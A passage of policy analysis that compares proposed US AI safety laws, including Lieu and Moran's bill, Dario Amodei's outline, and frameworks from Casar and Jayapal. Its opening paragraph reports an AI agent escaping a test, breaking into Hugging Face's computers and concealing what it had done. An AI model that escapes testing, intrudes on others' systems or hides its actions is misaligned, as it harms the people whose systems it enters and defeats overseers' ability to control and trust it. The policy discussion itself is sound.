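The definitions in Lieu and Moran's bill may exclude the kind of danger the bill was written to address. Two days before they introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a test and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rough, the agent also took steps to conceal what it had done. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. It might not have applied to this break-in, which began inside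 a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

### Blocking release until safety is shown

On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation with stronger conditions than any of these bills contain. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would require developers to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and meet safety thresholds before going further. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

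The waiting period is the easiest of these to enforce, since an inspector only has to check the dates against a record of what the company is doing, but it doesn't guarantee what people will learn in that time. The thresholds could stop a dangerous model, but someone would first have to define them and specify how to test for them.

Amodei's proposal is stronger than a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Companies can support a standard in public while seeking a weaker one in private, so critics are right to judge them by the text they give to legislators.

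Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would avoid the need to certify such systems, but officials would still need a test to decide which systems it covers. Developers would have a strong incentive to argue that their systems were controllable.

Under a framework proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal, developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. The framework is not yet a bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

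Jayapal and Hassabis both want a compulsory test, and they disagree mainly about what should happen before anyone has a good one. Hassabis would let developers keep releasing models until the test is shown to work. Jayapal would block the release of any model whose developer can't demonstrate that it is safe, even if no adequate test exists. Hassabis's rule is the worse choice if frontier models are dangerous, and Jayapal's is worse if they are mostly safe and useful. Nobody can yet measure which is the case, so legislators have to decide which mistake they would rather make. They could decide differently for a model that writes advertisements and one that can hack into a bank.
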